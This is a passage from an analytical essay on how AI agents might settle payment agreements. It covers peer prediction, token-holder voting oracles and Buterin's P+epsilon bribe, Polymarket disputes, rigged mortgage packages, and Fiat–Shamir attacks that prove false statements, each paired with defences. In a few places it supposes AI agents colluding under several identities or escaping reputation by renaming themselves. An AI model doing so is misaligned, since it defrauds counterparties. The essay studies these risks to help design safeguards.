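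Rational proofs ought to suit smart contracts, since the payer can't refuse to pay and, in the standard designs, the reporter needs no deposit. But the useful ones take many rounds of messages. Campanelli and Datta (2024), in *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, tried to remove the rounds by replacing the payer's random choices with a hash, and found that this breaks two leading designs. In one attack, the reporter takes an honest proof about one input and submits it for another input that differs only in places the payer won't check. Adding a fingerprint of the whole input to the hash stops that attack, but a reporter can still search for a false claim that earns almost full pay.

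All these payments also rely on the reporter gaining nothing elsewhere from a false answer. In the scheme with forty conditions, no lie costs the reporter more than $2 on average. If B stands to gain $20 from a lie, it can pay the reporter more than $2 to tell it and still come out ahead.

### Paying reporters who agree

Azar and Micali's payer can try one random case, but the bracket run has no cases that are cheap to try. An agreement might instead score each reporter by comparing their report with another reporter's. Peer prediction works this way, and it can also set the pay of checkers in a challenge system.

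The simplest agreement scheme pays two reporters if their answers match. This rewards each reporter for saying what the other is likely to say. An engineer who notices a hidden flaw in a bracket that looks strong is more likely to be paid for reporting that it is sound, since the other reporter probably missed the flaw.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, found a way to make such reports honest and combine them into one forecast:

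1. Reporters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last forecast, r, stands in for the truth. A reporter who moved the forecast from q₀ to q₁ receives r × ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)), multiplied by an agreed sum.
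4. The last k reporters receive a flat fee instead.

Suppose the agreed sum is $10 and the first reporter moves the forecast for the bracket from 50 to 90 per cent. The reporter earns $5.66 if the market closes at 99 per cent and loses $13.90 if it closes at 10 per cent, so the reporter needs to put down a deposit.

The flat fee deals with a temptation for reporters near the end. A reporter whose forecast will influence the last one can gain by exaggerating, because it earns more when two confident forecasts agree than when two cautious ones do. If its forecast is hidden from the last reporter, it is tempted instead to shade its answer towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues show that both temptations fade if enough reporters with independent information come in between. Suppose each reporter has its own test of the bracket, right 90 per cent of the time, and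 the tests err independently. By their formula, a reporter who expects the others to be honest then does best by being honest if six reporters come after it.

But their model assumes that reporters already have their information. Suppose each test costs 50 cents. With the $10 market, the first test earns its reporter $3.68 on average. If it passes, a second test earns $1.46, and if that passes, a third earns only 21 cents. The third reporter would do better to repeat the current forecast without testing, and so would everyone after it. The last forecast then contains no new information, and the argument for honesty no longer holds. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of effort to future work.

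Reporters can also settle on a lazy or false answer together. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, nobody earns a score, which makes laziness less profitable than honesty, but the reporters still collect their flat fees. If they all swap the meanings of yes and no, they earn exactly as much as if they had told the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these outcomes less plausible, and strangers would find it hard to agree on such a swap. Copies of one AI model might find it easier, and B could join under several names.

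*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, is sceptical of ordinary markets that settle at their own final price. It compares them to a bubble, in which an asset is worth only what others will pay. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers paid traders at the final prices because the replications took too long. The survey points out that the market's accuracy is not evidence for self-settling markets, because the traders had expected the replication results to decide their pay.

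Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with access to trusted reporters could have them report last. The parties to the bracket agreement could similarly close one market in fifty with the $100 run and score everyone against its result. This would tie the forecasts to the truth at an average cost of $2 a claim, but the parties could spend the same $2 on an ordinary random audit.

### Letting token holders vote

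Voting oracles pay for agreement on a larger scale. They rely on an observation by the economist Thomas Schelling that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever answer stands out. If a voter earns money by siding with the majority and expects the others to vote for the truth, it should vote for the truth too.

Three systems on Ethereum use this idea in different ways:

- In Augur, a reporter states the outcome and places a deposit. Anyone who disagrees can back another outcome with a larger deposit, and the two sides can keep raising the amount. If the deposits grow large enough, Augur splits into rival versions, and holders of its token must choose one. Tokens in a version that few people trust should lose most of their value.
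- Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token. Jurors in the minority lose part of their deposits to the majority, and the losing party can appeal to a jury about twice as large.
- UMA accepts a proposed answer unless somebody disputes it. Its token holders then vote, and those who vote against the majority lose some of their tokens.

Appeals to larger juries make it harder for a bribed verdict to stand, but they are expensive for a small agreement. If each juror receives $5, a jury of three costs $15. Three appeals, to juries of 7, 15 and 31, bring the total to $280. In a dispute over a $20 payment, a vote is therefore useful mainly as a threat, with the losing side paying the jurors.

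Voters also have to know the answer. Thousands of people already know who won an election, but an honest juror asked whether the bracket program outputs YES must spend $100 running it to earn $5. A juror who expects the others not to run it does better by trying to match their guesses, which will probably be YES if most claims are true.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described an attack on such votes in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose 101 voters decide whether B's claim is true. Those in the majority earn $1 and those in the minority lose a $10 deposit. The claim is false, but B promises $11.10 to anyone who votes for it and ends up in the minority. A voter then faces these payoffs:

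| Vote | The truth wins | The false claim wins |
|---|---|---|
| For the truth | +$1.00 | −$10.00 |
| For the false claim | +$1.10 | +$1.00 |

A voter now earns more by voting for the false claim, unless their vote would break a tie, in which case they earn $1.00 either way. If everyone votes for the false claim, it wins, nobody is in the minority, and B owes nothing.

B has to convince the voters that it would pay, and a smart contract can provide that assurance by holding the money and reading the result. At most fifty voters can vote for the false claim and lose, so B needs $555 in escrow. Tying up that sum for a week costs B about 56 cents, and B gains $20.

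The voters could counter B by arranging for exactly fifty of them to vote for the false claim. The truth would still win, and B would lose its $555. But any of the other 51 could switch sides and still earn $1.00, and a single switch would make B win and cost the remaining fifty $10 each. Secret ballots help only if voters can't prove how they voted. UMA hides votes while voting is open, but voters later reveal them, which gives a briber that proof.

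Appeals and Augur's split are better defences, because a voter who takes the bribe may lose more than one deposit. B would have to cover the fall in value of all the tokens the voter moves to the false version. That isn't worth doing for $20, but the same voters may decide thousands of agreements. The attack therefore has to cost more than the total an attacker could win from all their decisions, including side bets on how they will vote.

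A rich attacker could also buy a majority of the tokens used in the vote. The attack costs half the total value of those tokens, minus what the attacker can get by reselling the ones they bought. Someone who already holds a majority risks only a fall in the token's price.

### What "permanent" means

Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, sends disputed results to UMA's voters. In March 2025 they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. One token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that users had expected a different result but gave no refunds.

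A much larger dispute began in June 2026, when the United States and Iran announced an agreement. Bets totaling more than $345 million depended on whether it counted as a peace deal, according to Yang Chen's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* (2026). The terms required a deal to state that the military conflict had ended or would stop permanently, and excluded temporary ceasefires. Somebody proposed settling the bets as "yes", and UMA token holders objected.

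The objectors pointed out that nobody had signed anything and the interim agreement would reopen the Strait of Hormuz for only sixty days. The other side cited Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, who had called the agreement an immediate and permanent end to military operations. One contract, on whether the two countries would reach a deal by that Monday, had drawn $66 million in trading. Polymarket kept the contracts open during the dispute, so people could also bet on the outcome of the vote.

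The text of the memorandum seems to support the objectors. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (6 July 2026) describes the memorandum as temporary because it commits the two sides to sixty days of talks on a final agreement.

The voters were anonymous and didn't have to disclose their own bets. Nine of them controlled half of the voting power (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Buying a majority would cost more than the $345 million in bets only if the voting tokens were worth more than $690 million in total. That comparison probably overstates the danger, because an attacker could win only part of the $345 million. But the nine largest holders wouldn't have to buy anything. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging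 that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation.

The Iran dispute was about whether the two governments' announcements, which anyone could read, met the terms, so more computing power would not have settled it. In the bracket agreement, by contrast, the meaning of YES is clear and only the answer is hard to find. Better drafting could have helped the Iran agreement with little effort, for instance by stating whether an unsigned deal counts and how to treat a truce that leads to further talks.

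### Naming an AI model as the judge

Two agents can also name a judge in their agreement. Tomašev and colleagues allow AI agents to sit on the panels that decide disputes, and in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract, a language model chosen in advance rates the hotels. An AI judge has no tokens of its own to lose and gains nothing from a bribe, but whoever runs it might have tokens at stake or benefit from a bribe.

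A model of the size Solberg tested can read a few thousand words of evidence and rule on a claim for about an eighth of a cent. Even if a ruling cost a hundred times as much, about 13 cents, it would be less than 1 per cent of a $20 payment. The agents could therefore have every claim judged, not just the disputed ones.

The two sides would need to make the model's rulings repeatable, so their agreement should specify the hardware, software and random seed, as with audits of AI models. It should also include the exact instructions and a copy of the model that both sides can keep, since a company may change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

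A judge that always gives the same answer to the same question can still be wrong, and asking it again won't help. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the agents could set the payment and deposit as they would for a coarse simulation of the same accuracy. A majority of three such judges would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if they made their mistakes independently. Models trained on similar text probably share many of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

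For questions of meaning, a fixed model has an advantage over a vote by token holders, who can't promise in advance how they will vote. The agents can test the model before they sign. For example, they could describe a sixty-day truce, ask whether it counts as permanent, and reword the terms if either side dislikes the ruling.

The same model is much less useful for the bracket. It might guess from the drawings whether the metal will crack, as an experienced engineer would, and the agents could treat that guess as another coarse test. But it would have to run the program, which costs $100, to find out what the program outputs.

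## Conditions chosen by a party who knows or can influence the answer

Even when an agreement always pays the right party, one side can lose by signing it. The other side may have chosen the condition because it already knew the answer or could change the answer later.

The computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge and the economist Markus Brunnermeier give an extreme example in a talk, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*. A seller promises to pay $1 million if the Dow Jones share index a year from now matches the first five digits of a factor of a 10,000-digit number. Anyone can make such a number by multiplying two large primes, and only its maker will know the factors. Factoring even the 270-digit number described earlier took about 30 GPU-years.

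The seller can pick two primes whose opening digits are far from any level the index could reach, which makes the contract worth nothing. A buyer who treats those digits as random would put the chance of a match at 2 in 90,000 and value the contract at about $22. If the maker of the number were buying instead, it could pick a prime that starts with a likely level, and with 5,000 equally likely levels the contract would be worth $200.

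The seller also controls the evidence. If the index did match, the buyer couldn't prove it without the factor.

### Hiding bad mortgages

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can shut down a market. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a worthless "lemon". Buyers who can't tell which cars are lemons will pay at most $800. If the owners of good cars won't sell at that price, only lemons remain for sale.

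Banks that sell mortgages have a partial remedy. In an example from a magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. If the default rate is 15 per cent instead of 10, the expected value of the whole pool falls by $5 million, but that of the senior tranche falls by only about $150,000. The buyer therefore has little reason to care what the bank knows about the default rate. Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that, under certain assumptions, selling such a tranche is the best choice for the bank.

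*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows that this protection can fail when a bank sells many packages and decides which mortgages go into each. In the paper's simplest model, good mortgages default half the time and bad ones always default. The bank knows which classes of mortgage are bad, while buyers know only roughly how many are bad.

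Suppose the bank has 1,000 classes of 100 mortgages each. It makes 1,000 packages, each with 100 mortgages from different classes. A package pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its mortgages default. If every class is good, about one of the 1,000 packages fails. If 30 classes are bad and the bank mixes the mortgages at random, two or three packages fail. But if the bank puts all the mortgages from the bad classes into 100 packages, 30 in each, about 45 of those packages fail. The bank keeps whatever the mortgages earn beyond what it owes on the packages, so it profits from each failure.

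A buyer could easily spot this crude version, because any two classes normally appear together in about ten packages, but two bad classes would appear together in a hundred. In the version Arora and colleagues analyse, the bank moves only a small share of the bad mortgages. It adds just enough to some packages to push them over the limit, and the portfolio is so large that chance overlaps hide the pattern.

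To look for the pattern, a buyer can draw every class and every package as a dot, with a line wherever a package contains a mortgage from a class. A trap is a group of classes and a group of packages with more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call this a *planted dense subgraph*. A buyer with unlimited computing power could test every group of classes, but even the small example has more than 10^57 groups of thirty classes. An honest bank can't easily reassure the buyer either, because nobody knows a short way to prove that no such group exists.

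### What the trap costs

Arora and colleagues compare the losses of buyers who can rule out a trap with those of buyers who can't. Their formulas leave out constants and some smaller factors, so they give only rough estimates of the losses. The table applies them to 100,000 classes and 10,000 packages of 10,000 mortgages each, assuming the bad classes would cost buyers $100 if the bank sold its mortgages directly.

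| What the bank sells | Loss if buyers can rule out a trap | Loss if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The mortgages themselves | $100 | $100 |
| Packages that pay all or nothing | $10 | $316 |
| Senior tranches | $0.10 | $3.16 |
| All-or-nothing packages made from other packages | close to zero | about half the value of all the mortgages |
| Senior tranches made from other packages | close to zero | $3.16 |

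All-or-nothing packages of mortgages can lose more than the bad mortgages are worth because one extra default can cancel a whole payment. With a senior tranche, each default costs the buyer at most the value of one mortgage. Likewise, in agreements between agents, the party who chooses the condition has less to gain by rigging a payment that rises gradually than one that depends on a yes-or-no answer.

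In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove tampering even after the losses, because proving it requires solving a similar search problem. That would make it hard to sue the bank or to test the theory against the financial crisis of 2008.

### Objections to the mortgage result

In a comment on CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, Keith Irwin pointed out that Arora and colleagues hadn't calculated how long a search would take for packages that banks sell. Many problems that are hard in general are manageable at the sizes people meet in practice. Irwin also suggested that a buyer might need only an approximate price.

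Barak conceded that he and his coauthors had not studied real products in depth. But he replied that their assumption covers typical cases of the kind a bank would create, not just rare worst cases. He added that buyers in practice ran simple simulations, which would miss a rigged portfolio. Irwin's first objection still limits what we can conclude from the theorem about any particular portfolio. His second is weaker, since the assumption also rules out any fast estimate good enough to tell a rigged portfolio from an honest one.

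A bank's concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep it honest. In their talk, Arora and colleagues agree that reputation can solve any lemons problem, but then quote Alan Greenspan's 2008 admission that he had been wrong to trust banks' self-interest to protect their own shareholders. An AI agent that can start again under a new name has even less reputation to lose.

### Whether the search is still hard

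The theorem depends on the assumption that no fast method can detect these traps. The closest well-studied problem is *planted clique*. Each pair among n people is made friends with probability one half, then k of the people are chosen and all made friends with each other. The task is to tell whether such a group has been added.

Among a million people, an unlimited search could find a hidden group of somewhat more than 40. Known fast methods need the group to be at least some fixed fraction of √n, where n is the number of people, so √n is 1,000 here. In *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, Kunisky and Mao (2026) reduced the time for groups of about 0.33√n from roughly n^3 steps to n^2.37. Smaller fractions take longer, and they report that nobody has a fast method for groups well below √n. The assumption therefore stood at least until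 21 September 2026, the date of their paper.

*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) notes that detecting a planted dense subgraph is at least as hard as planted clique for certain sizes. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives evidence that identifying the members is hard for groups larger than √n, the range Arora and colleagues use. A buyer has an easier task because it only has to detect that a trap exists.

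Much of this evidence shows that particular families of algorithms fail. One family is tests based on simple polynomials. Researchers had conjectured that where these tests fail, every fast method fails, but *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a new paper titled *The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false*. The failure of these tests is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than it once seemed, though this doesn't give buyers a way to find traps.

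### The cost depends on who is computing

A hardness assumption can fail without making much practical difference. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For decades, nobody could improve much on a method that takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many other results assumed that nobody ever would. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that assumption with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean.

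For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent alone would cut the cost of a $100 search to $98.36. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the cost to halve. Someone who had bet $20 on the old assumption would have lost all of it, even though anyone relying on the search being expensive would have lost almost nothing.

The cryptographic weaknesses that US agencies announced in December 2026 are the opposite case, because outsiders can't tell how much easier an attack has become. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years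 later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* points out that neither company has named the affected algorithms. Experts have tried to infer them:

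- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring, might be safe for now.
- Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier official guidance already preferred the algorithms that Valsorda takes to be safe.
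- Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince's advice was to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

A secret method for finding the answer could make an ordinary agreement badly one-sided. Suppose A sells insurance that pays $1,000 if anyone breaks a certain cryptographic key within a year. A charges $1 because the best published attack would cost billions of dollars. If B has a private method that costs $50, it can buy the policy, break the key and make $949. Both agents understood the condition, but the finding cost C was billions of dollars for A and $50 for B.

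The calculations for audits and deposits used a single cost, C, of $100. An agent should treat that as its own cost and assume the other party's may be much lower.

### Changing the answer after signing

A party that doesn't know the answer may still be able to change it. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February 2026, pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A holder can buy or sell bitcoin elsewhere in the last few seconds to push the price past its starting level.

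Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 per cent. The rise was nearly four times as large in windows where the bet was still close to even, which is when a push is most likely to change the result. In those windows about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted.

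They then classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. A side with at least a 90 per cent chance just before the end lost 1 per cent of the time in normal windows, but 34 per cent of the time in windows classed as manipulated when the late trading went against that side. Traders who were only hedging would have had little reason to trade so heavily at that point, because the contract's value hardly depends on small price changes once one side is nearly certain to win.

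Over two months, 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in them. The 821 accounts broke even in the other windows. Dai and colleagues selected these accounts by their profits, so the $8.2 million is partly due to luck.

In August Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and from 14 August it used the average over the last 60 seconds. Under that rule, a ten-second push moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The late trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won. A longer contract also helped. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, which used the same settlement rule, showed only a 7 per cent rise in late trading and no detectable effect on prices.

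An agent that moves the bitcoin price once can win every bet it has made on the price at that moment, so agents should compare the cost of moving the price with the total at stake in such bets, not just with the $20 in one agreement. The bracket agreement is safer in this respect because neither agent can change what a fixed program outputs on a fixed input. If payment depended on whether a real bracket cracked, A could avoid paying by overloading the bracket.

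### Treating the offer as evidence

A party that didn't choose the condition can ask why the other side wants the deal. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that private information alone can't give rational people a reason to trade. They assumed that the traders start with the same beliefs, infer all they can from each other's willingness to trade, and have nothing else to gain from trading.

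Suppose B offers A an even $20 bet on whether the million rounds of squaring and adding 1 end on an odd number, and B picks its side first. A hasn't noticed the pattern and thinks the chances are equal. If B knows the answer with probability k, A loses $20 × k on average. A should refuse, because even a small k makes the bet a bad one.

But most agreements offer something besides a bet. If A also gains $10 from the deal in some other way, such as by reducing a risk to its business, A should accept unless k is above one half. Likewise, a bank's customers may buy mortgages from it because the bank needs cash more than they do. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem is therefore a reason for A to be suspicious, but it doesn't show which conditions are rigged. An agent that refuses every offer it can't check will also lose the honest ones, as in Akerlof's car market.

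Knowing who chose the condition helps A estimate k. In 2010 US regulators alleged that the bank Goldman Sachs and an investor who was betting against mortgages had worked together to select especially bad ones for a product called Abacus. According to the magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the buyers didn't know how the bank had selected the mortgages and lost almost $1 billion within months. Knowing who had helped to choose the mortgages would have given the buyers enough reason to be wary, even without finding a hidden subgraph.

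### Choosing sides with a coin

Two agents can make B's knowledge worthless by fixing the condition and the payments, then tossing a fair coin to decide who takes which side. The proof takes two lines:

- If one side of the agreement receives x, the other side receives −x.
- A's average result is therefore ½x + ½(−x) = 0, whatever x is.

This result holds whether the condition is true or false, and even if B knows everything about it. But it requires that neither agent can withdraw after the toss or influence the answer once it knows its side. In the five-minute bitcoin market, a manipulator could wait for the toss and then push the price in whichever direction it needed.

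The proof also assumes that the agreement pays according to the truth. Suppose A and B bet $20 on whether a large number has a factor that starts with 7, and the answer counts as "no" unless somebody shows one. B made the number and knows it has such a factor. If the coin gives B the "yes" side, B shows the factor and wins. If the coin gives A the "yes" side, B keeps quiet and A can't prove its case. A loses $20 either way, so the coin makes the bet fair only if both sides can prove the answer or B must reveal what it knows.

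The bigger drawback is that B's average result is also zero, which defeats the purpose of most agreements. If A and B tossed a coin over the bracket and B's design was sound, B would still have to pay A $20 half the time. A homeowner who tossed a coin with an insurer would sometimes have to pay the insurer after a fire. Weighting the coin doesn't help with the money. If the agents swap sides with probability r, A's average result is (1 − 2r) times what it would have been without the coin. An agreement that would have lost A money on average makes A money only if r is above 1/2, and then B loses.

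An agent that has to take one side of a bet, such as a trader that must accept somebody else's price, can still use the coin to choose its side. Choosing at random can help it avoid losing on average, even if it doesn't understand the condition.

### Drawing the instance after signing

The agents can instead keep their roles and leave part of the condition open until they have signed. For mortgages, a commenter on CITP's post suggested letting the buyer choose which ones go into a package, or having the two sides use a random number generator that both can inspect. In the example with 30 bad classes, random mixing would cut the number of failed packages from about 46 to two or three, and no one would have to search for a trap. The joint draw described earlier for audits would also work here.

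Arora and colleagues propose another solution, which leaves the bank in charge of the mixing. The payment depends on a tree of majority votes among the mortgages, so that a few bad ones matter less. To change the payment much, the bank would have to rig the packages so heavily that buyers could detect it. In their talk they call this design very preliminary.

A random draw works best for details that neither side cares about. A buyer doesn't care which package a particular mortgage goes into, but A wants to know whether this particular bracket will crack, so testing a randomly chosen one wouldn't be enough. The agents could instead draw the simulated loads at random, as long as they resemble the loads the bracket will bear.

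The draw also fails against a party that has a shortcut for every case. If the agents pick a random starting number for the million rounds of squaring and adding 1, a party that has noticed the pattern can still tell immediately from that number whether the last one is odd.

Some conditions are useful only if whoever writes them builds in a known answer. If A and B built the 10,000-digit number so that neither knew its factors, the seller couldn't rig it, but nobody could settle the contract.

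### Opening all but one

*Cut-and-choose* deals with this problem by letting B plant an answer but having A check B's method. The name comes from sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. B prepares fifty numbers and publishes them. A picks forty-nine, and B reveals how it made each one. If B made all forty-nine by the agreed method, the last number goes into the contract with its factors still secret.

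Because A inspects forty-nine of the fifty numbers, B has a 1 in 50 chance of escaping if it rigged one and no chance if it rigged more. A deposit of S/(k − 1) is enough to make rigging unprofitable, where k is the number of numbers and S is B's possible gain. For fifty numbers and a $20 gain, the deposit is about 41 cents. Auditing one claim in fifty requires a $980 deposit because A inspects only one claim instead of forty-nine.

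A can afford this many inspections only if each one is cheap. To inspect a number, A repeats a short procedure that turns a string of random digits into two primes. If B offered fifty brackets instead and A had to run the simulation on forty-nine of them, it would cost A $4,900.

B can also cheat while following the recipe. It can try one random string after another and keep only those that produce primes that favour it, and all fifty numbers will still pass inspection. In the share index contract this would take little effort, because most primes already start with digits that the index won't reach. To prevent this, B should first commit to its strings, and A should then add random digits to each one before B makes the primes.

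B will still know the factors of the last number. The agents must therefore fix the price and their sides before they make any of the numbers, and B must not be able to withdraw afterwards.

### Making the chooser prove the answer

The agreement can also place the burden of proof on whoever chose the condition, so that B loses if it can't prove the answer. This works well for planted answers, because someone who built the answer in can usually prove it easily. In the share index contract, the seller would have to reveal both primes at the end of the year or pay the $1 million. The buyer could quickly multiply them and check that they are prime. The same rule fixes the coin toss, since B can no longer win by keeping a factor secret.

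But B can prove a rigged answer as easily as an honest one. The seller who picked primes that the index doesn't cover would reveal them, show that there was no match and keep the buyer's money. The buyer needs the random draw or cut-and-choose to prevent that.

The rule can also deter honest choosers, since it is impractical for B to prove the bracket program's output and an honest bank can't prove that its packages contain no trap. But the bank can prove how it mixed the mortgages. If it publishes a numbered list of them before the joint draw, any buyer can repeat the shuffle and confirm that every mortgage is in the package the draw assigned to it.

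## Conditions written to defeat the check

A chooser can profit from a condition even if it doesn't know the answer and can't change it. It can write the condition so that the check gives the wrong result, requires too many resources from the other side, or depends on a phrase with two meanings.

### A program that predicts its own test

In the Fiat–Shamir method, a hash of B's commitments replaces A's random choices. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved this secure if the hash behaves like a random function. In the early 2000s, researchers built proof systems that fail with every real hash function, but they had designed those systems to fail, and programmers kept using the method. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) recounts how Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov later found a way to prove false statements in a commercial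 system. That system used a version of the GKR protocol, which works backwards through a computation from its output.

For a small example of the weakness, suppose a program outputs two numbers, and two zeros mean YES. GKR treats the two numbers as the values of a line at x = 0 and x = 1, then checks the claimed output at one random x. If the program outputs 5 and 4, the line is 5 − x. A false claim of two zeros gives a line that is zero everywhere. The two lines meet only at x = 5, so the false YES gets past this step only if A happens to pick 5, which is very unlikely.

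Suppose B writes a program that works out which x the hash will pick, calls it r, and outputs r and r − 1. These are never both zero, so the true answer is always NO. But the line through these outputs is r − x, which is zero at x = r, the only point the check tests. After that, B only has to defend a true statement about its program, so it can carry out the rest of the proof honestly.

B can't find r first and then write it into the program, because the hash covers the program and any edit changes r. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the way around this in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*. Applied to the two-number program, it works like this:

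1. B writes a program that contains the hash function, without knowing r.
2. B computes the program's fingerprint and makes it part of the input, along with the false output it plans to claim.
3. The program hashes the same items that the proof system will hash, so it gets the same r.
4. The program outputs r and r − 1, and B submits a proof that it output two zeros.

Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because B can put the new one into the program instead. The attack works with any hash function the program can compute.

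The same system can still be safe for programs that nobody wrote with the hash in mind. An ordinary bracket simulation would agree with a false claim at r only by a very unlikely coincidence. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) explains that the usual security proof fixes the program first, then introduces the hash as something the program cannot access. In practice, the hash function is a short piece of public code, and a party that writes the program after the hash is chosen can include it.

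The three researchers also showed how to hide such a program inside a useful one. In Quanta Magazine's example, a homework-grading program gives every student the right grade, but a student with wrong answers can produce a valid proof that it graded them "correct". B could likewise supply a simulation that is right about every bracket, then prove that it answered YES for a cracked one. A could test the simulation on a thousand designs and find no errors.

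### How much the attack matters

Specialists disagree about the danger. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the situation "still highly contrived" and doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that he worries more about ordinary bugs, since people would probably choose programs more efficient than the malicious ones. Canetti replied, in effect, that programmers often modify code to run on different operating systems, and an attacker might slip something into code that is hard to audit. Yogev thinks an attacker could use the method to steal money.

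Thaler's reassurance is weak for agreements between agents because it assumes that whoever picks the program wants an efficient one, and B may be picking the program to get paid.

A can avoid the problem by rerunning the program, because it still outputs NO. Random audits therefore still work, as do disputes that a referee settles by checking one step. A live proof is also safe from this attack if A picks x after B has committed to the program and its input. Kim's bound on the chance of a false proof covers only live proofs. With 40 layers that each read a billion values, a live proof takes 2,400 rounds of messages. Two computers could exchange these messages quickly, but an escrow program on Ethereum that handled one round per block would take at least eight hours.

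B has less freedom to defeat the check when the proof is about an AI model. Modern proof systems for AI models use GKR, but Sanjaya and colleagues assume that both sides know the model's architecture. Under that assumption, B can't simply add a hash function to the computation, as it could in a program it wrote itself.

### Defences against chosen programs

The researchers suggested making the hash more complex than any program the system will accept, so that no program can compute it. Before publishing, they told Polyhedra, which sells the system, and the company quickly issued a patch based on their suggestion. But Arnon and Yogev call this approach highly impractical in general, because programs are usually large and hash functions are simple by design. Whoever checks the proof must also compute the hash, so in the bracket example A would have to do more work than the program does, and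 could just as well rerun the program.

Arnon and Yogev instead add a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check:

1. B commits to the program, its input and the claimed output, and a hash of these sets the puzzle.
2. B solves the puzzle, which takes more steps than the program has.
3. A second hash, which covers the solution as well, determines r.

The program can't solve the puzzle during its own run, and B can't supply the solution as an input, because changing the input changes the puzzle. B solves it by building a large hash tree and revealing a few entries selected by another hash. A puzzle like Bitcoin's wouldn't be good enough, because a program could occasionally solve it with a lucky guess. For the bracket, the puzzle might add about as much computation as the run itself, which would cost a lot relative to a $20 payment but little relative to a $5,000 proof.

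Arnon and Yogev proved their method secure for three-message proofs, in a simplified model where the program can call the hash function. GKR needs many more messages and doesn't fit the model, so their result is good evidence that the method is secure for GKR, but doesn't prove it. They also list two specially designed systems that the puzzle doesn't protect.

Some computations have a stronger guarantee. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues built a special hash function and proved that it makes Fiat–Shamir sound for sum-check and GKR. Their proof covers circuits with a regular structure and assumes that a certain cryptographic problem is extremely hard. Arnon and Yogev consider hash functions of this general kind too inefficient for most practical uses.

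Google's proof system, Longfellow, has three defences. It proves one specialised computation instead of any program a user supplies, its hash is more complex than that computation, and it includes a form of Arnon and Yogev's puzzle. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues judged these measures adequate in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (2025). Yogev was one of the reviewers, so the review's assessment of the puzzle is not independent.

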